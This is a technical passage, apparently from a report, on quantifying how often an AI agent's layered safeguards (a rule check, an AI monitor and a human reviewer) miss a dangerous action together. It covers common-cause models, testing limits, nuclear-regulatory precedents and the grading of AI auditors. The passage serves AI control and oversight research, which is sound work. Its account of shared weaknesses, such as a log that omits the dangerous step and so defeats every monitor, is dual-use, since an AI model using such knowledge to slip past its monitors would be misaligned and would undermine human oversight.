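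Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how many reviewers it would take to reveal a shared shock. They compared two models in which each reviewer misses 10% of faults and any two reviewers both miss 4.9%. In the first model, some faults escape every reviewer, while in the second, difficulty varies smoothly from fault to fault and enough reviewers would catch everything.

| Number of reviewers | All miss, if some faults defeat everyone | All miss, if difficulty varies smoothly |
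|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Telling these two models apart therefore takes at least three reviewers. A mixture in which 1% of faults escape every reviewer is much harder to detect, because three reviewers would together miss 3.3% of faults, almost the same as if there were no such faults. Yet the miss rate could never fall below 1%, however many reviewers were added, and that would be disastrous for a catastrophe budget.

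### Shared uncertainty about the miss rates

These calculations treat p as a known number, but a developer has only an estimate. If the test cases were easier than the dangerous actions the plant will face, all three safeguards will miss more often than they did in testing. Such a shared error raises the expected joint miss rate even if the safeguards miss independently.

Suppose the three safeguards have the same true miss rate, which is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The average is still 1%, but the expected rate at which all three miss is

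(0.005³ + 0.015³) / 2 = 1.75 in a million.

The higher miss rate raises the average of the cubes more than the lower one reduces it. Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function works the same way, with variation between inputs instead of uncertainty about the safeguards.

Risk analysts often describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the median is m, the average of pⁿ is mⁿ × exp(n²σ²/2). The average of p itself is m × exp(σ²/2). Dividing the first by the nth power of the second gives the amount by which shared uncertainty inflates the product:

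exp(n(n − 1)σ²/2).

Analysts usually state the uncertainty as an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, which equals exp(1.645σ). An error factor of 3 gives a σ of 0.67 and an inflation of about 1.6 for two safeguards, 3.8 for three and 15 for four. With an error factor of 5, the inflation is about 2.6 for two and 18 for three. These figures assume that the budget uses average miss rates. If it uses medians, which are lower, the product for three safeguards is about 7.4 times too low at an error factor of 3.

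An error factor of 3 is not especially pessimistic for AI. The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested let through 3% of one automated attack and 19% of another. The inflation also depends on how far the estimates share errors. If finding one safeguard worse than its test result gives no reason to doubt the others, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and there is no inflation. Testing all the safeguards on the same cases, or against the same attacker, makes a shared error more likely.

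The inflation applies only to the term for separate misses. The shared term, βp, is proportional to p, so its average stays the same. The overstatement factors in the earlier tables therefore should not be multiplied by the inflation. With an assumed β of 0.1, the plant's separate misses coincide less than once in a million dangerous actions, so making that term 3.8 times larger leaves the total at about 1 in 1,000. Shared uncertainty about p matters most to a developer with good evidence that β is close to zero.

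A developer who is uncertain about β can use its average value, because the joint miss rate rises almost in proportion to β. That average can be much higher than the most likely value. If the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that β is 0.001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.5, the average is about 0.05. The budget then overstates safety by a factor of about 500, nearly all of it from the less likely case.

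### The chance that the argument is mistaken

A calculation may also be wrong in a way that none of its parameters describes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of disaster on the condition that the argument for it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

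In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million risk, a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be much more likely that the report was flawed than that it was correct.

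Ord and colleagues collect estimates of how often serious work contains mistakes. One study they cite estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Together, these rates make a flaw rate of one in a million hard to believe for safety calculations, though none of them was measured on such calculations.

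"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible mistakes into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. For the plant's budget, the model is the weak part, because the theory is ordinary probability, which is in little doubt, and the calculation is short. The model assumes that the safeguards are independent, that the list of routes to disaster is complete, and that the agent proposes only one dangerous action a year. An analyst who has already allowed for shared causes through β should count only the other possible mistakes.

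Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a serious mistake of this kind, and that such a mistake would make the yearly chance of disaster 1 in 1,000. Both numbers are assumptions. The possibility of this mistake alone then adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, ten times the whole budget. A fourth safeguard would reduce the calculated risk to 1 in 100 million if the misses were independent, but it would not reduce this added risk unless it also protected against the mistake.

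One objection is that a mistake could just as easily make the true risk lower than the calculated one. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but when the calculated risk is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, and nearly any other value would be higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work could justify a very low figure. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument makes it less likely that both are wrong. This is right, but the independence of the arguments needs to be checked as carefully as that of the safeguards, because two safety arguments that use the same test results or come from the same team can share a mistake.

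### Many copies of one system

Shared causes also matter when an operator runs many copies of one system in different places. Suppose 1,000 chemical plants use identical AI agents, and each agent has a 0.001 probability of failing dangerously in a given year. If β is 0.1, a tenth of each agent's failures come from a cause that also makes the other 999 fail, such as a faulty update. The probability that all 1,000 fail together in a given year is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. If failures were independent, it would be 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰.

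The expected number of failures is one a year in both cases. With the shared cause, separate failures contribute 0.9 a year, and the rare event in which 1,000 agents fail contributes the other 0.1. In most years, the operator would notice nothing unusual. At least one agent would fail in about 59% of years, compared with 63% if failures were independent, because a tenth of the expected failures are concentrated in the rare event.

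The pattern also depends on this calculation's assumption that a shared cause affects every copy. In the binomial model that Lagos and Ávila describe, a shock usually leaves some copies working. If we again assume a pairwise beta factor of 0.1, and there are no failures outside shocks, a shock would occur about once a century and disable about 100 of the 1,000 agents. The expected number of failures would still be one a year.

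If the harm from each failure doesn't depend on the others, 100 failures do the same total harm whether they happen together or are spread over time. But emergency services and suppliers that can cope with one accident at a time might be overwhelmed by 100 in the same week, which would make the total harm greater. A budget that only adds up the risk of each plant gives the right expected number of failures but leaves out the chance of this larger disaster.

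For copies of the same software, β could be much higher than 0.1. In the extreme case where β is 1, all 1,000 agents would fail together once in 1,000 years on average and never separately. The operator would then have a 99% chance of seeing no failure in the first ten years.

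## What can be claimed without assuming independence?

The chemical plant's three safeguards cannot all miss an action unless the best of them misses it. However their failures are related, the joint miss rate is therefore at most the smallest of the three miss rates. Mathematicians call this limit and its lower counterpart the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For n safeguards with miss rates p₁ to pₙ,

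max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all miss) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

If three safeguards each miss 1 in 100 actions, the joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0, if no action gets past all three, to 1 in 100, if they all miss the same actions. The separate miss rates alone are not enough to narrow this range. The plant's owners can guarantee only that the joint miss rate is at most 1 in 100, a bound 10,000 times the figure in their budget. A fourth safeguard that also misses 1 in 100 would not improve this guarantee.

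### The midpoint rule in WASH-1400

The analysts who wrote WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study, needed single numbers and had bounds nearly as wide as these. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, explain the rule they used with the example of an operator who may forget to reopen two valves after maintenance. The lower bound is the product of the two error probabilities, as if the errors were independent. The upper bound is the smaller of the two probabilities. The analysts assumed a lognormal distribution between the bounds and took its median, which is the geometric mean, or the square root of the bounds multiplied together. For the plant's three safeguards, the rule gives

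√(0.000001 × 0.01) = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the budget's figure and a hundredth of the guaranteed limit.

Nothing justifies the rule's choice of the midpoint. The NRC's outside reviewers, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". Their example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods all fail. One rod fails about 1 time in 10,000, so independence gives a lower bound of 1 in a trillion. For the upper bound, the study assumed that all three rods fail in 1% of the cases where one does, which gives 1 in a million. The midpoint, calculated as the geometric mean of the two bounds, is 1 in a billion.

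Lewis and colleagues called the lower bound absurdly low and saw no reason to think the truth lay midway between the two bounds. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of distribution. A normal distribution would put it at the ordinary average of the bounds, about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times higher. For the chemical plant, the same change would raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200.

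Samanta and Mitra add that the rule underestimates joint failures by a larger factor as components improve, because the lower bound falls so fast. For three safeguards with the same miss rate p, the rule gives √(p³ × p), or p². The beta-factor model gives about βp, so using the rule amounts to assuming that β equals p. If β is 0.1, the rule's estimate is about right for safeguards that miss 1 action in 10, but 10 times too low at 1 in 100 and 100 times too low at 1 in 1,000.

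Lewis and colleagues advised that when data are scarce, analysts should report bounds instead of a single number and carry them through the rest of the calculation. They also said the bounds must be narrow enough to be useful. For safeguards, that requires measurements of joint misses.

### Tighter limits from measured joint misses

Three safeguards cannot all miss together more often than any two of them do. If tests showed that one pair of the plant's safeguards misses together on 1 action in 2,000, then all three would miss together on at most 1 in 2,000, whatever the third safeguard does. That limit is 20 times lower than the one from separate miss rates, but still 500 times the budget.

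Pairwise tests seldom show how far below the limit the true rate lies. For the three pumps described earlier, the range of 1.6 to 40 in a million for a total shared failure depended on one family of models. Without those models, the lower figure drops to zero.

Test results also contain sampling error. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives a method that allows for it, which the researchers call a certificate. It sets a lower limit on the probability that every agent in a group succeeds. They applied it to four agents that ran on the same model and attempted the same 717 missions. The calculation has four steps:

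1. Count how often each agent succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together, and how often each group of three does. For four agents, this gives 4 + 6 + 4, or 14, frequencies.
2. Put a confidence interval around each frequency. The 14 intervals share a 5% allowance for error, so each can be wrong with a probability of at most 0.36%. All 14 are then right with at least 95% confidence, even if their errors are related.
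3. List the 16 possible patterns of success and failure, and treat the probability of each pattern as unknown. These probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Each frequency is the sum of some of them. For example, agents 1 and 2 both succeed in four of the patterns.
4. Search all the sets of 16 probabilities that fit the intervals for the one in which all four agents succeed least often. Since every condition is a sum, this is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers can solve reliably.

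If the intervals are right, the search includes the true probabilities, so the true success rate cannot be below the minimum found. The method needs no assumption about how the agents' failures are related, but it assumes that the missions are independent draws from one population. The result applies only to the models, missions and arrangement tested.

Using only the ten frequencies for single agents and pairs, the researchers could certify that all four agents succeed on at least 24.55% of missions. Adding the four frequencies for groups of three, from the same missions, raised this bound to 41.16%. All four agents actually succeeded on 53.28%. Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling error, because knowing the 14 frequencies exactly would have narrowed the range to 52.7–53.4%.

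Adding frequencies does not always help, because each one takes part of the 5% allowance and so widens all the other intervals. The researchers can prevent a loss by dividing the allowance among all 14 frequencies from the start, which lowers the ten-frequency result slightly, to 23.57%.

In this experiment, a simpler method would have done better. All four agents had attempted the same missions, so an ordinary confidence limit on the observed 53.28% would have certified about 50%. The linear program is more useful when developers have tested overlapping groups of components but never the whole system.

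For safeguards, the program would search for the highest probability that all of them miss. With three safeguards that seldom miss, that probability is the upper confidence limit on the joint miss rate of the pair that misses together least often. The method can therefore use joint tests well, but it cannot replace them.

### Why a fitted model can get worse with more data

A developer could instead fit a model of dependence to the pairwise results, such as the Gaussian one in the previous section, and report a confidence limit from it. The researchers prove that if the model overstates reliability, the chance that this limit is valid falls towards zero as more data are collected.

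In their example, three components each succeed 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A Gaussian model that fits these figures exactly implies that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time, but the figures also allow a rate as low as 33.0%. A and B succeed together 46.5% of the time, as do A and C. These rates add up to 93%, but A succeeds only 60% of the time, so all three must succeed together at least 33% of the time.

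If the true value is 33.0%, the model's estimate is 6.2 percentage points too high, however many tests the developer runs. The developer subtracts a margin for sampling error, but that margin halves each time the number of tests quadruples. Once the margin is smaller than 6.2 points, the supposed lower limit is usually above the true value.

The researchers simulated this 200 times at each sample size, with a limit that was meant to be valid 95% of the time:

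| Missions | Valid limits when the model is wrong | Valid limits when the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The limit from the linear program was valid in every run. No test of single components or pairs could have shown the developer which of the two situations applied, because those tests would give the same figures in both. Chen's study exposed the Gaussian model's error only because all 67 AI models had answered the same questions.

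### Three million tests

The most direct way to find the joint miss rate is to test all the safeguards together and count. Suppose a developer puts n dangerous actions before the whole stack and none gets past all three safeguards. If the true joint miss rate were q, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − q)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that q is below one in a million, the developer needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

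n ≈ ln(20) / 0.000001 ≈ 3 million.

If one action did get through, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million.

The human reviewer would not have to see all three million actions. If the rule check and the AI monitor together let through 1 action in 2,000, only about 1,500 would reach the reviewer. These would preferably be mixed with enough harmless actions that the reviewer did not expect danger. A large company could also afford to run three million automated checks.

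The hard part is finding three million dangerous actions that resemble those the agent would really propose. Small variations on a few hundred examples would mostly repeat the same tests. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, require that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use and that testers can reliably tell whether each result is correct. They consider such testing feasible for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000.

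A test that the developer can stop at any time does not reduce the number of trials needed. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes one that works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each success, at odds that would be fair if the system only just missed its target. If the system misses its target, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so doing so is good evidence that the system meets the target. But if the target is one failure in a million, even a gambler who stakes almost everything each time needs about three million successes in a row to reach 20 dollars.

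Aviation software has much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system allowed to fail on one ten-hour mission in a billion. Ten thousand copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

Redundancy appears to avoid this problem only if failures are independent. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program that each fail on 1 input in a million, with a majority vote deciding the output. At one input per second, the system would fail at a rate of about 1 in 100 million per hour if the versions failed independently. Without assuming independence, the rate could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour.

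To find the system's true failure rate, engineers need to know how often each pair of versions fails together. The formula includes this joint rate without multiplying it by any small number. Each pair must therefore fail together no more often than the whole system is allowed to fail, and showing this takes about as much testing as showing that the whole system meets its limit.

A long record without joint failures does not establish independence either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

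Butler and Finelli also rejected using a better model of joint failures. Experiments can disprove such a model at failure rates high enough to observe, but cannot confirm it at rates too low to observe. The alternatives are to accept a less demanding target or to rely partly on evidence other than testing, such as mathematical proof.

### A safeguard that may be perfect

A proof can justify multiplying failure probabilities even when failures are not independent, as Littlewood and Rushby showed for systems with two channels. One of them had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that could each shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The backup used simple hard-wired circuits and might have had no design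 faults.

Channel A is the complex one and channel B is the simple one. B is perfect if it would never fail dangerously, however long it was used. The probability that A fails on a given demand is p_A, and the probability that B is not perfect is p_B. The argument has three steps.

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
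2. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, which does not change from one demand to the next. If p_A is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the probability that A fails on this demand. Therefore P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) = p_A.
3. Multiplying by the probability that B is imperfect gives P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. It therefore holds even if the two channels' failures are completely dependent. Difficult inputs, which make ordinary programs fail together, do not affect the bound, because a failure of A may show that the input was hard without making B more likely to have been built with a fault.

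The chemical plant could use this result if its rule check were simple enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The AI monitor and the human reviewer would together act as channel A. Suppose tests show that those two miss the same action at most 1 time in 10,000, and assessors give the rule check a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. The bound is then

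0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

exactly the one in a million that the budget requires. Testing the monitor and reviewer to that level would take about 30,000 dangerous actions with no joint miss, a hundredth of the number needed to test the whole stack.

This figure combines a 99% chance that the rule check never misses a dangerous action with a 1% chance that it has a fault, in which case the plant may be depending on the other two safeguards alone.

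The probability of imperfection is also a judgement, which assessors base on proofs, design analysis and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 are credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience making such estimates. If a test or proof reveals a fault at this stage, the claim of perfection is lost, and they would replace the whole channel. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes also using the operating records of earlier, similar systems. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

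### When doubts about both channels are related

The derivation treats p_A and p_B as known, but assessors can only estimate them, and a single discovery may change both estimates. If A fails in testing, for example, assessors may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make a fault in B more likely. The expected value of p_A × p_B is then higher than the product of the two estimates.

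Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that a common fault affects both channels, and assuming that the system always fails if it does. With P_A and P_B as the estimates when there is no common fault, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which matches a limit that British nuclear assessors place on claims about common-cause failure. With P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the total is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would fall only to about 1 in 100,000.

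At the chemical plant, the same C would raise the bound from 1 in a million to 11 in a million, so the plant would no longer meet its budget. To use a smaller C, the owners would need evidence that no single fault, such as a log that leaves out the dangerous step, defeats all three safeguards.

A fuel emergency in 2005 shows how a mistake in the requirements can defeat both a system and its monitor. An Airbus A340 lost power in two engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault kept the computer that controlled fuel transfer from sending commands to the pumps, but the aircraft's software still judged it the healthier of the two fuel computers. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken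 idea of what made a computer healthy.

A follow-up paper, *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013), gives a method that does not require estimating how the assessors' doubts are related. The method multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. The doubts of 5% and 10% can be added however they are related, for the same reason that a budget can add the risks of different failures. But the result does not limit the failure probability in the remaining 15% of cases, so it does not show that the overall risk is near 1 in 100 million.

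### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby therefore do not treat a proven program as perfect, and assessors have to include the chance of a wrong specification when they estimate the probability of imperfection. If the rule check's proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and its specification has a 1 in 50 chance of omitting a dangerous action, that probability is about 1 in 48. The plant's bound, before adding C, roughly doubles to 2 in a million. A better proof would hardly lower the bound, because nearly all of the probability of imperfection comes from the specification.

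This reasoning works if the mistake affects only the rule check. If the AI monitor's prompt and the reviewer's instructions come from the same incomplete list of hazards, the omission could defeat all three safeguards, and its probability belongs in C. Writing the specification separately from the prompt would make the bound easier to defend, though two teams can still overlook the same hazard.

A monitor can also do what its specification requires and still cause harm. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor's alarm triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

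Littlewood and Rushby argue that the match between a rule and the danger it represents varies from one situation to another, so it cannot be called perfect or imperfect. It has to be measured as a reliability. This brings back the problem of difficult cases, because the situations that a rule describes badly may also be the ones that an AI monitor or a human finds hard to judge. The bound is therefore most useful for dangers that a rule can define directly, such as opening a valve while the pressure in a tank is above a fixed limit. It is much less useful for a broad requirement such as "take no harmful action", where deciding what counts as harmful is most of the task.

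A specification that covers only some dangers still helps, but the dangers it leaves out can exceed the risk budget. Suppose the rule check covers 90% of dangerous actions and the other two safeguards jointly miss 1 in 10,000 of the rest. The uncovered actions alone contribute 0.1 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the whole budget of 1 in a million. The specification would have to cover 99% of dangerous actions to bring that contribution down to 1 in a million, and the developer would need evidence of that coverage.

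## How should a budget allow for shared causes?

The two shutdown systems at Sizewell B could fail together on no more than about 1 in 10 million demands. The usual split was 1 in 1,000 for the main computer system and 1 in 10,000 for the backup, multiplied together. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that the justification for multiplying relied on the backup being simple hardware. For two complex computer systems, the guide says that multiplying the claims "remains an open question despite significant research". ONR therefore expects a simple hardware system alongside any computer system that cannot provide enough reliability by itself, although an operator can argue for an exception.

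### Rules that replace the product

ONR also limits the reliability an operator may claim for a system, however much redundancy the system has. The table combines this guide with the general rules in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014).

| Subject of the claim | Lowest failure probability ONR normally accepts |
|---|---|
| Common-cause failure of a simple system | 1 in 100,000 |
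| Common-cause failure of a complex or novel system | 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 |
| One computer-based safety system, fully justified | 1 in 10,000 |
| One computer-based system without a robust justification | about 3 in 10 |
| Several low-integrity computer systems in one accident sequence, taken together | about 1 in 10 |

A limit of this kind has the same effect as the floor in the beta-factor model but doesn't require an estimate of β. ONR describes 1 in 100,000 as its judgement of what current data and methods can support, and would consider a lower figure in exceptional cases. An operator who needs more reliability than the limit allows must provide at least two independent safety measures.

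The last row is the closest match to the chemical plant. There, ONR is concerned that operators could add up many small credits for modest computer systems whose software might fail in the same way. If that rule applied to the plant's rule check and AI monitor, it would allow them a combined factor of about 10, whereas the plant's budget allows 10,000.

ONR (2026) is revising these principles. It released a draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* for consultation in July and plans to publish the final edition by the end of the year. The draft principle on common-cause failure no longer gives a number. It states that the possibility of such a failure, rather than the number of redundant parts, limits a system's reliability. Under the draft, analysts should also consider dependence between one person's actions, between different people, and between people and systems,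 so that they don't multiply human error rates into unrealistically low figures.

US policy on digital reactor controls sets no numerical limit. Instead, the applicant supposes that a shared failure has happened and shows what protects the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the current version in May 2023, and Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, issued it to staff. It has four points:

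1. The applicant assesses the whole facility for vulnerability to shared digital failures, in a depth that matches the risk.
2. The applicant analyses each supposed failure with realistic estimates, a risk-informed method or both.
3. The applicant shows that the design prevents or mitigates the failure, or that the failure is not significant for risk. Otherwise the plant must have a diverse means of protection, with documented reasons why the same cause is unlikely to disable it.
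4. The main control room has displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system, unless the applicant proposes an equally safe alternative.

The risk-informed option is new. Dorman (2022) asked for it on the staff's behalf in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, so that an applicant could sometimes justify having no diverse automatic system. If a chemical plant followed the US approach, its operator would assume that all the plant's AI safeguards had approved a dangerous action, and would then have to show what else could stop it.

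In layer-of-protection analysis, the usual method at process plants, engineers credit a protective layer only if it works independently of whatever started the accident and of every other layer they count. IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in these plants, is especially strict about protective functions that run on the ordinary control system. Engineers may credit each one with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10, and may count no more than two against one accident, or one if the control system started the accident. An AI monitor that runs on the same model as the agent and reads the agent's log would have difficulty qualifying as a separate layer.

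Aircraft manufacturers use three studies, described in the industry guideline ARP4761, to check the independence assumed in their fault trees. In a zonal analysis, engineers go through the aircraft compartment by compartment, looking for equipment that could damage its neighbours. In a particular risks analysis, they trace everything that one event, such as a burst tyre or a bird strike, could affect. In a common-mode analysis, they take the failures that a fault tree combines at an AND gate and look for a single error in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance that could cause them all.

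### Which defence removes which coupling factor

ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) sorts dependencies into four groups. Components may share a service such as electric power, a location, a characteristic such as their operating principle, or a human process such as maintenance. Each group needs a different defence. The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to AI safeguards.

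| Coupling factor | Defence in a nuclear plant | Counterpart for AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Distance, or barriers such as firewalls between diesel generators | Separate machines and credentials, so that one intrusion cannot disable every safeguard |
| Support services | A separate power or cooling supply for each system | A separate source of evidence for each safeguard |
| Operating principle | Control rods in one system, borated water in another | A fixed rule or a hardware device beside an AI monitor |
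| Supplier | Different manufacturers, traced down to their subcontractors | Models from different companies that do not descend from one base model |
| Maintenance | Separate teams working at different times | Different authors for prompts and rules, and updates on different days |

Removing one coupling factor leaves the others in place. ONR cites the Fukushima accident of 2011, in which a single event disrupted all the safety systems regardless of their diversity, layout or separation. It concludes that safety systems should not all rely on the same electrical power. Similarly, two monitors from different companies can fail together if both read the same log.

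Changing the supplier may also remove fewer shared causes than it seems to. ONR warns that global supply chains make diversity hard to demonstrate, because two manufacturers may buy a part from the same subcontractor. Ghanem makes a similar point about AI models from different companies, which typically share much of their training text. A rule-based check does not depend on that text for the kinds of fault it covers, which may be why the rule-and-judge pairs in Yang's study shared fewer misses than pairs of judges.

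Unlike the defences in the table, staggered testing limits how long a shared fault lasts instead of preventing it. Suppose staff test each of three safeguards every three months. If they test all three on the same day, a fault that has disabled all of them goes unnoticed for about six weeks on average. If they test one safeguard each month, the average is about two weeks, provided they check the other two as soon as one fails its test. Staggering maintenance can also prevent some failures. If staff change the monitor's prompt one week and the rules the next, they may notice a mistake in the first change before repeating it.

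### Grading an auditor by the components it shares

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed a way to record such dependencies when one AI system audits another. They give each audit three grades from 0 to 3, whereas professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. The first grade reflects who controls the auditor, the second reflects which components it shares with the audited system, and the third reflects who could have altered the evidence without detection. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

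Shared components matter because they limit what extra auditors can achieve. Let γ be the probability that a shared component makes every reviewer miss a given fault, and let q be the probability that a reviewer misses it when no shared cause is at work. Counting the audited system as the first of k reviewers,

P(all k miss) = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

Adding auditors that share the same components shrinks only the second term, so the probability of escape can never fall below γ. The group of pumps had the same lower limit, since γ equals βp. The table shows the result when each auditor misses 10% of faults.

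| Grade | Components shared with the audited system | Assumed beta factor | System and one auditor both miss | Floor with any number of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same model version, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 1 | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | 0.70 | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| 2 | Different model family, company and tools; at most a shared cloud service | 0.46 | 4.9% | 4.6% |
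| 3 | No shared learned component, and a separate source of data | 0.05 | 1.4% | 0.5% |

At grade 0, the first auditor cuts the share of missed faults from 10% to 9.0%, and adding a thousand more would barely lower it further. An auditor independent of the system would cut it to 1%.

None of these beta factors comes from measurements of auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the values of 0.90 and 0.70 and the 10% miss rate. The 0.46 is their upper limit from Kohli's judges, and the 0.05 is the top of the range that IEC 61508 gives for diverse programmable electronics. The floor also exists only if some faults defeat every reviewer that shares the same components, which Kohli's results do not establish.

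The grades are more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting detection rates. In one comparison, an outside firm audits a system using the same model family. It catches 9.9% of the faults the system missed and, at a declared reporting rate of 90%, reports 8.9%. An internal team with different models and tamper-proof records catches 85.9% and, at a declared reporting rate of 60%, reports 51.6%. If the internal team's models kept the beta factor of 0.46, it would report 30.6%, still more than three times the outside firm's figure. On these assumptions, sharing a model family with the audited system lowers the percentage of faults reported more than sharing an employer does.

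A company that will not disclose which components its system uses cannot get more than grade 1 for shared components. The disclosure also has to describe what is running. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and gave no warning, so its name and version number would have misled an auditor.

Evidence with a high grade can still be incomplete. The proposal describes a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses with a tool that read at most 8,388,608 bytes. For 74 addresses the tool returned exactly that many bytes, so it had probably cut the page short. A digital signature on such a record would be valid, but the end of the page would still be missing. The chemical plant's log could leave out the dangerous step in the same way. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to show whether the observation finished,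 what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

### The chemical plant's budget with a line for shared causes

The plant's owners can begin by listing what their three safeguards have in common:

- all three read the agent's log;
- the rules, the monitor's prompt and the reviewer's instructions come from one list of hazards;
- the agent and the monitor run on models trained on much of the same text;
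- the reviewer sees the monitor's verdict before deciding;
- one team updates the rules and the prompt on the same day;
- some dangerous actions are hard for anyone to recognize.

The owners can estimate the first cause separately. Suppose an inspection of past records shows that the log omits the dangerous step in 1 case in 1,000. This rate needs its own line in the budget, because the developer measured the miss rates with complete logs. The owners cannot estimate the other causes individually, so they cover them with β.

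No data give a beta factor for this combination of rules, model and human. The IEC 61508-6 checklist goes no higher than 10% for a pair of channels, and it was written for electronic hardware. The upper limit of 0.46 for AI judges from different companies suggests 0.5 as a cautious value. With a miss rate of 1 in 100 for each safeguard and one dangerous action a year, the budget becomes:

| Line | Calculation | Disasters per million years |
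|---|---|---|
| All three miss separately | (0.5 × 0.01)³ | 0.1 |
| The log omits the dangerous step | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Other shared causes | 0.5 × 0.01 | 5,000 |
| Total | | about 6,000 |

The total is 6,000 times the budget of one per million years. Better safeguards of the same kind would not close that gap. To show the owners which improvements would help, the next table leaves out the log and compares several changes to the safeguards.

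| Change | Miss rate of each safeguard | β | All three miss, per million dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.50 | 5,000 |
| Halve β and leave p unchanged | 1% | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| Halve p and leave β unchanged | 0.5% | 0.50 | 2,500 |
| Halve only the separate misses | 0.75% | 0.67 | 5,000 |
| Halve only the shared misses | 0.75% | 0.33 | 2,500 |

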